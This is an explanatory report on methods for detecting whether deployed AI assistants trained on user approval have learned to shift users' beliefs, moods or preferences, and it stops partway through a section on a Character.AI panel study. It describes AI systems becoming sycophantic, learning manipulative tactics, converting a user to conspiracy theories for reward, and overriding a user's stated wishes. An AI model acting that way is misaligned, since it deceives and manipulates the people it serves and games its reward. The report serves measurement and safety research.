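# Detecting whether deployed AI assistants have learned to shift users' beliefs, moods or preferences

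## What has to be shown, and why anyone suspects it

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on human approval. People judge the replies, and training makes the kinds they like more frequent. This might also teach an assistant to shift the beliefs, moods or preferences of the people judging it. It is hard to tell whether a deployed assistant has learned to do this, largely because users choose which assistant they talk to, how much, and when to stop. Differences between heavy and light users may therefore have existed before they started using an assistant.

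### Training on approval

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to continue a passage plausibly. Its developers train it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system gives each reply a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. ChatGPT's reward combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The judges may be paid annotators or the users themselves. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic may train Claude on chats that users rate with a thumb up or down, according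 to its *Is my data used for training*.

A score that depends on a person can rise because the replies get better or because the person becomes easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a system can leave a user called Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them, so the first exposure loses the system 100 points, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who awards 100 points for every later exposure. Over three or more rounds, converting Bob is the highest-scoring strategy, even if nobody intends it and Bob would have refused at the outset. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that models learned manipulative tactics in experiments with simulated users, even when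 only 2% of the users were susceptible.

A public example of this worry came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. One of the changes was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic: it affirmed users' views and actions whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Tests with a small number of users before release had looked fine because those users liked the model. OpenAI still has a commercial incentive to train on user feedback. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that the shift towards one-click feedback had greatly increased daily use,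 and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asking staff for "better use of user signals". OpenAI's account of the episode describes the model's behaviour but does not measure whether anyone's beliefs, moods or preferences changed.

### Four claims

Influence here means a change in a user's beliefs, moods or preferences caused by the assistant's behaviour, whether good or bad for the user. Learned influence comes from behaviour that the assistant acquired in training because it earned more reward. The usual alternative explanation for both is selection, in which users choose the model, or the amount of use, that suits who they already are, and leave when it does not.

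Take a user, Dana, who starts using an assistant in January for work emails. By April she is asking it about quarrels with her sister and whether to change jobs, and she says she would find it hard to decide without it. Someone who hears this might conclude that the assistant has learned to make her dependent. That conclusion runs together four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

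1. Dana changed.
2. The assistant caused the change.
3. The behaviour responsible came from the assistant's training.
4. Training favoured that behaviour because it raised reward.

To show that Dana changed, someone has to ask her the same questions in January and in April. The January answers are the baseline, a measurement taken before the exposure under study. If she is asked only in April whether she relies on the assistant more than she used to, her answer depends on her memory as much as on her reliance. And if she had already been using it for a year by January, her January answers include any effects of that year, so they are a baseline only for the next three months.

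One person's answers vary for many reasons, so researchers average over many people and report the change in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores differ between people. If reliance scores have an SD of 20 points, an average rise of 4 points is 0.2 SD, which would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. Researchers also report a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true change. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 studies out of 100. A rise of 0.2 SD with an interval from 0.1 to 0.3 is decent evidence that people changed. If the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5, there may have been no change.

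Cause is harder to show, because it requires comparing what happened with something nobody observed. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how the person would have changed had the system done nothing. Perhaps Dana's marriage ended in February and she would have relied on whatever was available. Selection can also make a whole population look as if it had changed. If the people whom the assistant suits stay and the rest leave, April's users will be more reliant on average than January's, even though no individual changed. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that people with very high use report more dependence, which would be expected whether use increased dependence or dependent people used it more.

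The standard remedy is to assign people at random to use the assistant or not, or to use different versions of it. With enough people, the groups then match on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about, such as divorce and loneliness. Any later difference between the groups that is too large for chance must come from what they were assigned. A trial that compares two versions can still miss an effect they share. If both foster reliance equally, the trial will find no difference, and a reader could easily take that to mean that both are harmless.

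Companies constantly run such trials, called A/B tests, but they choose which outcomes to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Meta that randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the company's assistant, two of them trained on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. The version without this training got about 1 heart per 1,000 prompts. The most heavily trained version got 1.28, a difference of 0.28 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.37), and the mildly trained version got about 0.10 more than the untrained one (0.01 to 0.19). These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user sends many prompts, so the real intervals are probably wider and the smaller difference may not be distinguishable from zero. The larger difference looks solid, and it shows that changing the model caused users to send more hearts.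 But a heart only indicates that a reply pleased someone, and the users who sent more of them may have had the same beliefs and wants as before.

Selection effects can also return after random assignment. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned its social chatbots for engagement over 15 versions, with week-long randomized tests in which the best results were 19.4% more "depth" and 8.8% more "breadth". Breadth is averaged over everyone assigned to a version, while depth is averaged only over those who used the chatbot that week. A version that put off casual users could therefore raise depth without anyone chatting more. Breadth also rose in seven of the eight tests after launch, which makes that explanation unlikely for most of them, but a study of reliance that surveyed only the users who remained in April would have the same problem.

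Even if a trial shows that the assistant made people like Dana more reliant, training may not be the cause. Companies put standing instructions before every conversation, and these change the assistant's behaviour without retraining. OpenAI's first fix in April 2025 was an edit to its standing instructions. Memory features can also affect behaviour, and OpenAI saw cases where they made sycophancy worse. Or Dana may have told the assistant to be decisive and not give her options. To attribute the effect to training, researchers would have to identify a specific behaviour, such as offering to make the next decision too, and show that it causes the reliance. They would then have to show that the behaviour was less common in the model before a particular stage of training, given the same instructions and prompts.

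Even then the habit could be an accident, copied from the example replies or carried in by some unrelated change. What it takes for reward to be the reason can be stated fairly exactly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), analyse an idealized version of the training. Their result for light training pressure, applied to a behaviour that a reply either shows or does not, comes to this:

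change in frequency ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

Here p is the share of replies to a given prompt that showed the behaviour before training, and β is how hard training pushes towards reward. The behaviour becomes more common if replies that show it score higher on average than those that don't, but its share barely changes if p is near 0 or 1. When β is large, average scores are a less reliable guide because a few replies with extreme scores can dominate. The evidence needed for Dana's case is therefore the reward scores for replies with and without the behaviour, which usually only the developer has.

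Han and colleagues give a clear example of reward teaching a model a habit. Users often send a heart at the end of a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The paper compares three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. As that weight rose from 0 to 0.1 to 0.3, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% to 2.8%, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished. Nobody has shown that this habit changed any user's beliefs, moods or preferences.

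Learned influence, as defined here, covers both cases where the change in the user earns the reward and cases where it is a by-product. Offering to decide for Dana may earn an immediate thumbs-up, with her reliance as a by-product. Or, as with Bob, the reward may come later, from the person she has become. The obvious remedy for one kind may make the other worse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the April update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where the user comes to regret the effect and later ratings show it, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait. But in Bob's case, the longer the period over which the system adds up his satisfaction, the more reward it gets from converting him.

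### Influence and manipulation

Even if all four claims held for Dana, that would not prove the assistant had wronged her. Good information also shifts beliefs, and good tutors influence their students. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that people routinely depend on one another's influence, and that the important distinction is between malign and benign influence.

Manipulation is the narrower notion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence, and works only if these survive the person's scrutiny. On this view, manipulation always causes a process harm, even when it fails, because it is an attempt to subvert the person's own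 deliberation. It causes an outcome harm only if the person's belief or behaviour changes to their disadvantage.

In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 10,101 participants rated their view of a question from 0 to 100, either discussed it with a model or read a set of cards, and then rated it again. Ratings can change for good or bad reasons, so the researchers call the result persuasive efficacy and avoid the word manipulative. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successful it was at changing people's views. Counting these cues in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring changes in users' views, and a measured change doesn't show whether the model used them.

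According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Definitions based on deliberately subverting someone's reason are hard to apply to a habit that a model picked up in training and that no person chose. Influence is an easier concept to work with because it requires only that the assistant caused a change in the user, whether or not anyone intended it.

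### Why preferences are the hardest case

A belief is something a person takes to be true, with more or less confidence, and can often be checked against a fact. If Dana comes to think that the assistant knows more about her medication than her pharmacist does, somebody can test that. A mood is how she feels over hours or weeks. No fact makes a mood right or wrong, but people broadly agree that less misery is better than more. Preferences are what she wants, or would choose over something else. Her reliance on the assistant is mostly a preference, since she would now rather ask it than decide alone. Dana would normally be the one to judge whether that is good for her, but she would be relying on preferences that have themselves changed.

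Carroll and colleagues give this example. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by doing what she asked. Alice ends up truly content and, if asked, approves of what the assistant did. But she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request, and her later approval is a result of the change it is supposed to justify.

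Following her original wishes isn't a safe rule either, because it would hold people to whatever they wanted when they signed up and rule out the changes they seek from teaching or therapy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose wishes should count. Every one either left room for influence that people may not want or was too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious ones accepts influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as good as having no assistant, which in Bob's case means the system can do nothing. A researcher can do something more modest for Dana by asking her in January how she would like to be making her decisions by spring, asking again in April, and keeping both answers.

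## Measuring beliefs, moods and preferences before and after use

Asking users the same questions before and after use detects a shift only if their answers change when their beliefs, moods or preferences do. Two trials together used most of the available instruments. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a joint trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to versions of an open model that the researchers had made warmer or colder.

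### Beliefs

The simplest way to measure a belief is with a slider from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues used one to record how strongly participants supported a policy before and after they discussed it with the model. A single answer is noisy because people misread questions, round their answers and change their minds within hours. Researchers therefore often ask several questions about the same belief and average the answers, which reduces the noise.

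To measure belief in AI consciousness, Kirk and colleagues asked whether AI assistants are really conscious, whether they have emotions, whether they know that they exist, whether insults hurt them and whether thanks please them. The answers had correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 with one another, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in step. A standard formula turns this into reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not noise. For k questions with a typical correlation of r:

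reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

One such question has a reliability of 0.56 to 0.72. Five together reach 0.86 to 0.93.

Extra questions help only if they concern the same thing. Kirk and colleagues also asked how conscious AI assistants seem when people interact with them, but the answers had correlations of only about 0.3 with those to the other five questions, so the researchers analysed them separately. A person can be sure that an assistant isn't conscious and still find that it seems conscious. The researchers asked all of these questions only once, after the exposure. With random assignment, that is enough to compare groups, but it can't show how much any one participant's views changed.

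Another weakness of sliders is that 50 can mean either "I have thought about this and it is evenly balanced" or "I have no idea". Kirk and colleagues separated these cases by asking for confidence ratings alongside their two main consciousness questions. Confidence also matters when an assistant agrees with people. Suppose that in January Dana already thinks a quarrel with her sister is her sister's fault, and puts this at 90 out of 100. After three months of sympathetic replies, she may be far surer of it and less willing to hear her sister out but still answer 90, so the slider would record no change.

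To tell whether beliefs have become more accurate, researchers need statements with known answers, because attitudes and confidence don't show accuracy. Asking people how informed they feel, as Kirk and colleagues did after policy discussions, is no substitute, since someone who has accepted a confidently stated falsehood also feels informed. A better test is to ask Dana for the probability that each statement is true and take the squared difference between her answer and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. An answer of 90% gives a penalty of 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while an answer of 50% always gives 0.25. The test should mix true and false statements, because an assistant that made her more credulous would raise her confidence in both, which would look like learning if all the statements were true.

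This works for questions about her medication. But she mostly talks about whether her sister is being unfair and whether she should change jobs, and it doesn't work for those questions because they have no established answer to check against.

### Moods

Mood changes by the hour, so researchers try to measure it close to the conversation. Kirk and colleagues had participants mark a grid just before and after each emotional conversation, with one axis for how pleasant they felt and the other for how energised. Fang and colleagues also collected ratings before and after each daily session. These ratings don't depend much on memory, but they miss later changes. Outside a trial, people may open the assistant because they feel low, and low moods often lift on their own. Their ratings would then improve on average even if the conversation had no effect.

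Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer models briefly lifted people's mood but had no discernible benefit for their emotional or social health after four weeks. Mood ratings after each session are therefore not enough to detect longer-term effects, which require a measure of something that changes more slowly. Both trials used the ULS-8, an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale.

The UCLA form has people rate how often each of eight statements describes them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Six describe disconnection, such as lacking companionship, feeling left out, or having people around them but not with them. The other two are positive: being outgoing, and being able to find companionship when one wants it. Researchers reverse the scores on these two, so that "never" scores 4, and then average all eight. The reversal gives some protection against careless answers, because someone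 who circles "often" for every statement scores 3.25 instead of 4.

Participants in the MIT trial started with an average score of 2.22 and an SD of 0.77. Moving one answer by one step, say from "rarely" to "sometimes", raises a person's score by 0.125 points, or 0.16 SD. An average effect of 0.2 SD is therefore equivalent to a little more than one such change per person.

The scale may be slow to register a change. The form doesn't specify a time period, and "I am an outgoing person" describes character more than the past month. Daniel Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores on the 20-item version and their scores a year later. That stability helps distinguish lonely people from others, but it could also mean that the effects of four weeks with a chatbot would barely show in the scores.

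The total loneliness score also mixes feelings, such as feeling left out, with things that are at least partly circumstances, such as having nobody to turn to. When Kirk and colleagues looked for items that rose and fell together across their questionnaires, some loneliness items grouped with anxiety, depression and general wellbeing, and others with social connectedness. Fang and colleagues therefore had good reason to add a scale that counts people, with questions such as how many relatives someone has seen or heard from since last week. If the assistant kept Dana company while she stopped calling her friends, her loneliness score might improve, and only the count would show that she had less contact with them.

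### Preferences

Researchers can measure preferences by asking people what they want or by observing what they choose. Kirk and colleagues asked participants before and after the month of conversations how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future, on a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". Answering has no consequences for participants, and people do not always predict their own behaviour well.

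The weakness of questions about dependence is that they can miss mild cases. Fang and colleagues took five statements from a scale of emotional dependence on other people and reworded them to be about the chatbot. One describes "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot becomes distant. After a week of use, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most participants disagreed with nearly every statement. Such statements can identify people in serious trouble, but Dana, who would merely rather ask than decide alone, might score 1 in both January and April.

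Two questions in the other trial come closer to her case. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. But answers to the second question would also rise if the assistant were simply useful, since people use assistants to get advice they can act on.

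Choices that require people to give something up are harder to fake. At the end of the trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Participants who said goodbye had also reported more sadness when the week's conversations ended (65.6 out of 100, against 35.9 for the rest), which suggests that the choice reflects attachment, though probably not only attachment. Some people may have said goodbye just to be polite, since goodbyes were fairly common even with the coldest version of the model, and 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt more negative about it afterwards, against 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

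For Dana, the most informative choice would be between the assistant and a person, which neither trial reports offering. A researcher could ask her to name a decision she is facing, offer half an hour on it with either the assistant or a human adviser, and then provide whichever she picked. The price, privacy and wait would have to match, or she might choose the assistant only because it is free and available at midnight. The researcher could then vary the wait for the person to measure the strength of her preference in minutes. If she would wait an extra 20 minutes for the person in January but no extra time in April, she may have become attached to the assistant or learned that its advice is better, so the researcher would still need to ask about her beliefs.

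Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys much. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each session how likeable and engaging they found the model. They measured wanting by a weekly rating of "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This is a weak measure of wanting, since a person may be sad that something is over just because she enjoyed it. The item's meaning also changed during the study. In the first three weeks, participants had more conversations coming on Monday, but in the last week the conversations were ending for good, and most of the rise in sadness occurred then.

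The researchers also drew a trend line for each participant on both measures, and found that 23.0% came to want the model more while liking it less. If a coin toss had decided whether each line went up or down, 25% of participants would have landed in that group, so the percentage is poor evidence of how many people were becoming dependent. Differences in that percentage between people assigned to warmer and colder models are better evidence.

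### Reading the conversations

A company has conversations from all its users but questionnaire answers only from those who respond. Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiers, to search ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues without any human reading them. Each classifier is a question that a language model answers about part of a conversation.

The classifiers run in two tiers. Five broad ones first check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and dependence. Each of the other 20 is linked to one or more of these five and runs only if a linked one gives a positive result. Twelve check the user's messages, for example for signs that the user is seeking support or prefers the chatbot to people. Six check the assistant's messages, and two check a user's message together with the reply.

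The "Pet Name" classifier is a simple example. Its prompt describes the task as analysing the emotional content of chatbot conversations and includes the question "Does the assistant's message involve the use of a pet name", with "honey", "sweetie" and "baby" as examples. The model sees a snippet of conversation and answers yes, no or unsure for the last message only, using the earlier ones as context. Under standing rules, it must disregard any fiction that the user wants help writing.

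The first tier saves a great deal of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content, but the second tier never receives the conversations it misses. The first tier's dependence classifier is meant to flag people who rely on the model for emotional validation or support. If Dana asks in a businesslike tone which of two jobs she should take, all five broad classifiers may well return negative results, and the system will record nothing. It also matters whether a classifier is applied to the assistant's messages or the user's. An increase in the assistant's use of pet names could influence the user, but only the user's messages can provide any evidence of an effect.

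Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples, then compared classifier results with survey answers from about 400 users. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the ones for affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot. This is moderately encouraging, but the users had volunteered by answering a pop-up, and the study compared different people at one time. It does not establish that a person's classifier results change when her feelings do.

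Longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. When the classifiers judge messages one at a time, a single flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 message in 100. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they wrote like everyone else.

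Phang and colleagues propose a correction, which asks how likely a random sample of K messages from the conversation would be to include a flagged one. With N messages, of which m are flagged:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and conversations shorter than K keep their original score of 0 or 1. If K is 10, a conversation of 100 messages with one flagged message scores 0.1 instead of 1. When the researchers applied this correction to the MIT trial, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to other users', but the overall pattern stayed similar. The main results use the uncorrected scores. For conversations from the ordinary product, the researchers had the model judge each conversation as a whole, so there is no count of flagged messages to correct. Longer conversations may still be flagged more often because they contain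 more text.

Researchers can also use text to measure changes in mood within a conversation. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined 131,484 emotional or personal conversations, out of about 4.5 million from April 2025. In conversations with at least six user messages, the researchers compared the mood expressed in the first three with that in the last three. A small Claude model rated each set from "very negative" to "very positive", and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −1 to +1. On average, the mood users expressed became slightly more positive over coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) adds that no change was the most common result and that large swings in either direction were uncommon.

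The ratings measure the mood users express, which may differ from the mood they feel. The rating prompt tells the model to ignore the subject and judge only the tone, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" would count as positive. People also tend to begin a conversation by describing what is wrong, then turn to what to do about it, and often finish with thanks. Anthropic acknowledges that this pattern alone could produce some of the improvement. For example, a user might open with "I'm so angry with my sister" and close with "ok, thanks, that's helpful" while still feeling just as angry. The six-message minimum also excludes users who leave after two messages because the assistant annoyed them.

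The rating model's mistakes matter less than users' habit of thanking the assistant at the end. The model agreed with the existing labels for 92.4% of film reviews but only 67.6% of tweets, where it also had to recognise neutral ones. Random errors of this kind largely average out over thousands of conversations, but the effect of the thanking habit does not. A researcher would have to ask some users, preferably a few hours later, to find out how much of the shift they really feel.

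### What goes wrong between two measurements

Even a good instrument can mismeasure change if it is first used after people have started talking to the assistant. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and social contact before the trial, but emotional dependence and problematic use only from the end of the first week, because these questions were about effects of the chatbot that participants had been assigned. If average dependence had been 1.20 on the first day, 1.45 after a week and 1.50 at the end, the measured rise would have been 0.05 instead of 0.30. A late first measurement can also distort comparisons between groups. If one version of the chatbot made people more dependent within days, treating the week-one score as a starting point would subtract part of the effect.

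A questionnaire on the first day would not have fully solved this, since 47.2% of the participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. Researchers could ask participants beforehand about whatever chatbot they use most. They could also compare the final scores of randomly assigned groups without adjusting for week-one scores, which loses some precision but keeps the early effect.

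Participants may also guess what a study is about. Someone who must answer questions every week about needing the chatbot will soon suspect that the researchers are worried about dependence, and may understate or exaggerate it. The MIT trial ended every survey with information about mental health support, which was a sensible precaution but also hinted at this concern. Comparing groups that answer the same questions removes only part of the problem, because a person talking to a strikingly affectionate chatbot has more clues to the study's purpose than a person talking to a bland one. Researchers can hide the important questions among others, ask participants at the end what they thought the study was for, and include a choice that requires them to give something up, as Kirk and colleagues did with the goodbye.

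People also leave studies, and rarely at random. The MIT trial enrolled 2,539 people and kept 981, or 39%, after losing those who dropped out and excluding those who missed too many tasks or surveys or hardly used the chatbot. Comparing each person's scores before and after use does not fix this. Suppose 50 of 100 users become 10 points more reliant and the other 50 become 10 points less reliant, so the average change is zero. If 20 of the less reliant users lose interest and skip the April survey, the remaining 80 show an average rise of 2.5 points, even though each person's scores are correct. Kirk and colleagues had much better retention. Of the people who had at least one session, 91% reached the end, and there was no sign that any group lost more people than the others.

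People's interpretation of a rating scale can change between measurements. In January Dana might call herself "quite reliant" because she uses the assistant every day. By April she has met people who ask theirs what to have for lunch, and she now calls the same habits "slightly reliant". Her score falls although her behaviour has not changed. Researchers can ask her in April to rate her January self by her present standards, but her answer then depends on her memory. Questions about countable things are less affected, such as how many of her last five important decisions she discussed with the assistant first, and how many with a person.

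Regression to the mean can create a change where there was none at all. Any score combines something lasting with something temporary, such as a bad week or a careless answer. People with extreme scores are more likely than others to have had the temporary part push them in that direction, and next time it probably won't. If the average and the spread stay the same, the expected result on a second test is:

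expected distance from average = reliability × first distance from average

Reliability here means the correlation between two tests of the same people. If a researcher picks users who score 2 SD above average for loneliness on a scale with a reliability of 0.7, close to Russell's 0.73, their expected score on the second test is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 SD above average. This drop of 0.6 SD is expected even without any intervention. With the average and spread from the MIT trial, it is a fall from 3.76 to 3.30 on the ULS-8. A company that offered its loneliest users a new companion feature and surveyed them again a month later could easily credit the feature with this drop.

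A critic could also mistake regression to the mean for harm, because users picked for unusually low loneliness will tend to score as lonelier next time. In the MIT trial, Phang and colleagues found that people with higher starting scores on any of the four main outcomes tended to see those scores fall, and they note that regression to the mean could explain this.

One remedy is to select users on the first test, test them again before the exposure begins, and measure change only from the second test. If the temporary part of the first score has gone by then, users will start at about 1.4 SD and stay there if the feature has no real effect. Loneliness that takes months to pass would still be fading during the study, so the researcher also needs a comparison group selected by the same rule but not given the feature.

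## Following heavy users over months

A company can follow its users for months without asking them anything, because it already has their conversations. OpenAI did this for three months from late 2024, in the part of the study by Phang and colleagues that covered the ordinary ChatGPT product. Two other research groups used questionnaires to follow chatbot users for about a year. In all three studies, people chose how much to use a chatbot, so the results are better evidence of who changed than of what caused the change.

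### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

Published figures for the size of OpenAI's analysis differ. The current version of Phang and colleagues' paper reports about 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations. The first version gave over 4 million conversations in the abstract and over 3 million in the introduction, and the MIT Media Lab's web page for the paper still shows the older abstract. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint post by OpenAI and the lab, mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". This probably refers to classifications, since it is close to their number and more than ten times the number of conversations. Three million conversations is the best-supported figure. That is about 12 classifications per conversation, which is plausible because most of the 25 EmoClassifiers run on only some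 conversations.

The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak to ChatGPT and it answers aloud in real time, because they expected speech to bring out more emotional use than text. They called someone a power user if, on any single day, that person was among the 1,000 who sent the most messages in this mode. They added people to the list as they qualified and never removed anyone. For comparison, they took a random sample of voice mode users. They classified only voice conversations, so anyone who always typed would not appear in the results.

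In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers gave positive results 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversations choose voice. The MIT trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, found no clear evidence that talking aloud made people express more emotion.

In mid-November 2024, a pop-up invited both groups to answer 11 questions. OpenAI received 4,076 replies, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from the comparison group. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. The pop-up appeared only on the website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many of the people of most interest may never have seen it. The survey also ran only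 once, so it could not track how answers changed over time. One question asked whether ChatGPT had increased or decreased the user's desire to interact with other people, but users had to remember the change and judge its cause themselves.

Power users differed from the comparison group more in their conversations than in their survey answers. They triggered every classifier more often, and some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often. The researchers then narrowed the power users to about 6,000 who held over 80% of their conversations in English. Emotional use was rare even among these heavy users. For most classifiers, most of them triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Positive results were regular only in the top tenth, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations.

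To see whether users were changing, the researchers calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered a given classifier each day. For each user and classifier, they fitted a straight line to these daily shares and took its slope. They did this only for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the power users. Most slopes were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. Phang and colleagues say they lacked the information to tell whether the rises came from "model behavior or exogenous factors (e.g. life events)".

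Some of the rises may not be real changes at all. Suppose a user has m conversations a day for n days in a row, and each has the same probability p of triggering the classifier throughout. The slope will still differ from zero by chance, typically by about:

standard error of the slope = √( [p(1 − p) / m] ÷ [n(n² − 1) / 12] )

For a user who has five conversations a day for 14 days, each with a constant 10% chance of showing emotional use, the slope of a line fitted to the daily rates would typically be off by 0.9 percentage points a day, or about 12 points between the first day and the last. Roughly one in six such users would show a rise at least that large without having changed. With 60 days of data, the typical error shrinks to about 6 points over the whole period. Researchers could find out how many rises to expect by chance by shuffling the order of each user's days and fitting the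 lines again. Phang and colleagues report no such comparison, so the number of people whose emotional use actually rose is unknown.

### Joining on an extreme day

The rule for choosing power users might also explain the falling trends. People joined the list on a day when they used the voice mode unusually heavily, so regression to the mean implies that most of them would use it less afterwards. But the trend lines track the share of conversations with emotional content, which would fall with usage only if people's busiest days also tend to be their most emotional ones.

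Some people seem likely to become heavy users during a short crisis, and their classifier rates may then fall as it passes. Suppose a user normally triggers a classifier in 30% of her conversations. A crisis raises this to 60% for three days, and she talks to the assistant enough to enter the top 1,000 users. Afterwards her rate returns to 30% and stays there. If her record starts with the crisis and covers 14 days, the fitted line falls by 2.2 percentage points a day, or 28 points in total. If it covers 60 days, the total fall is still 8 points. Yet her usual rate is the same as before, and the assistant has neither harmed nor helped her. People may also have their longest conversations on their busiest days, which would add to the fall because the classifiers flag long conversations more often.

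The bias could also run the other way. Someone who joined the list after five hours of Spanish practice would have had an unusually unemotional day, and her share would tend to rise later. The rule can easily produce falling trends, though it doesn't guarantee them, so flat or falling trends are weak evidence that ChatGPT left these users unchanged.

OpenAI could test this by leaving out each person's first two weeks on the list and refitting the lines. Most of the falls should disappear if they came from crises that had passed. OpenAI could also fit the same lines for the random sample, whose members were not chosen for having an extreme day.

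Neither check would show what happened before people joined the study. Phang and colleagues note that their rule may bias the results because it selects people only once they already use the assistant heavily. If an assistant gradually drew a user from ten minutes a day to four hours, the study would start tracking that user at four hours and might well record their use as stable.

### A year on Character.AI

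In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly asked 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, romantic partners or therapists, how they were doing. Of these users, 439 answered again an average of 362.5 days later.

The researchers measured three kinds of engagement. Interaction intensity combined time spent using the chatbots and answers to questions such as whether the chatbots had become part of the person's daily routine. The researchers assessed companionship use from a question about why people used the chatbots and from people's descriptions of the relationship. Self-disclosure was how freely people shared personal matters. Well-being was the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, including life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging. Everyone had used the service for over a month before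 the first survey, and 49.5% for over a year, so there was no baseline from before they started.

Losing 63% of the participants makes simple comparisons between the surveys misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. People with lower well-being were more likely to return, which explains part of the drop. People who used the chatbots intensively were less likely to return, so the panel also lost many of the users who mattered most to the study.

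Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a method named after the economist James Heckman. They estimated each person's probability of returning from the baseline answers and from how many tasks the person had previously completed on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants. They turned this probability into a correction term, called the inverse Mills ratio, and added it to their equations:

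λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability of returning, z is the matching point on a standard bell curve and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. Someone with an 80% chance of returning gets a λ of 0.35, and someone with a 37% chance gets 1.02. People who return despite a low chance of doing so probably share something that the survey did not measure, and λ lets the model adjust for it.

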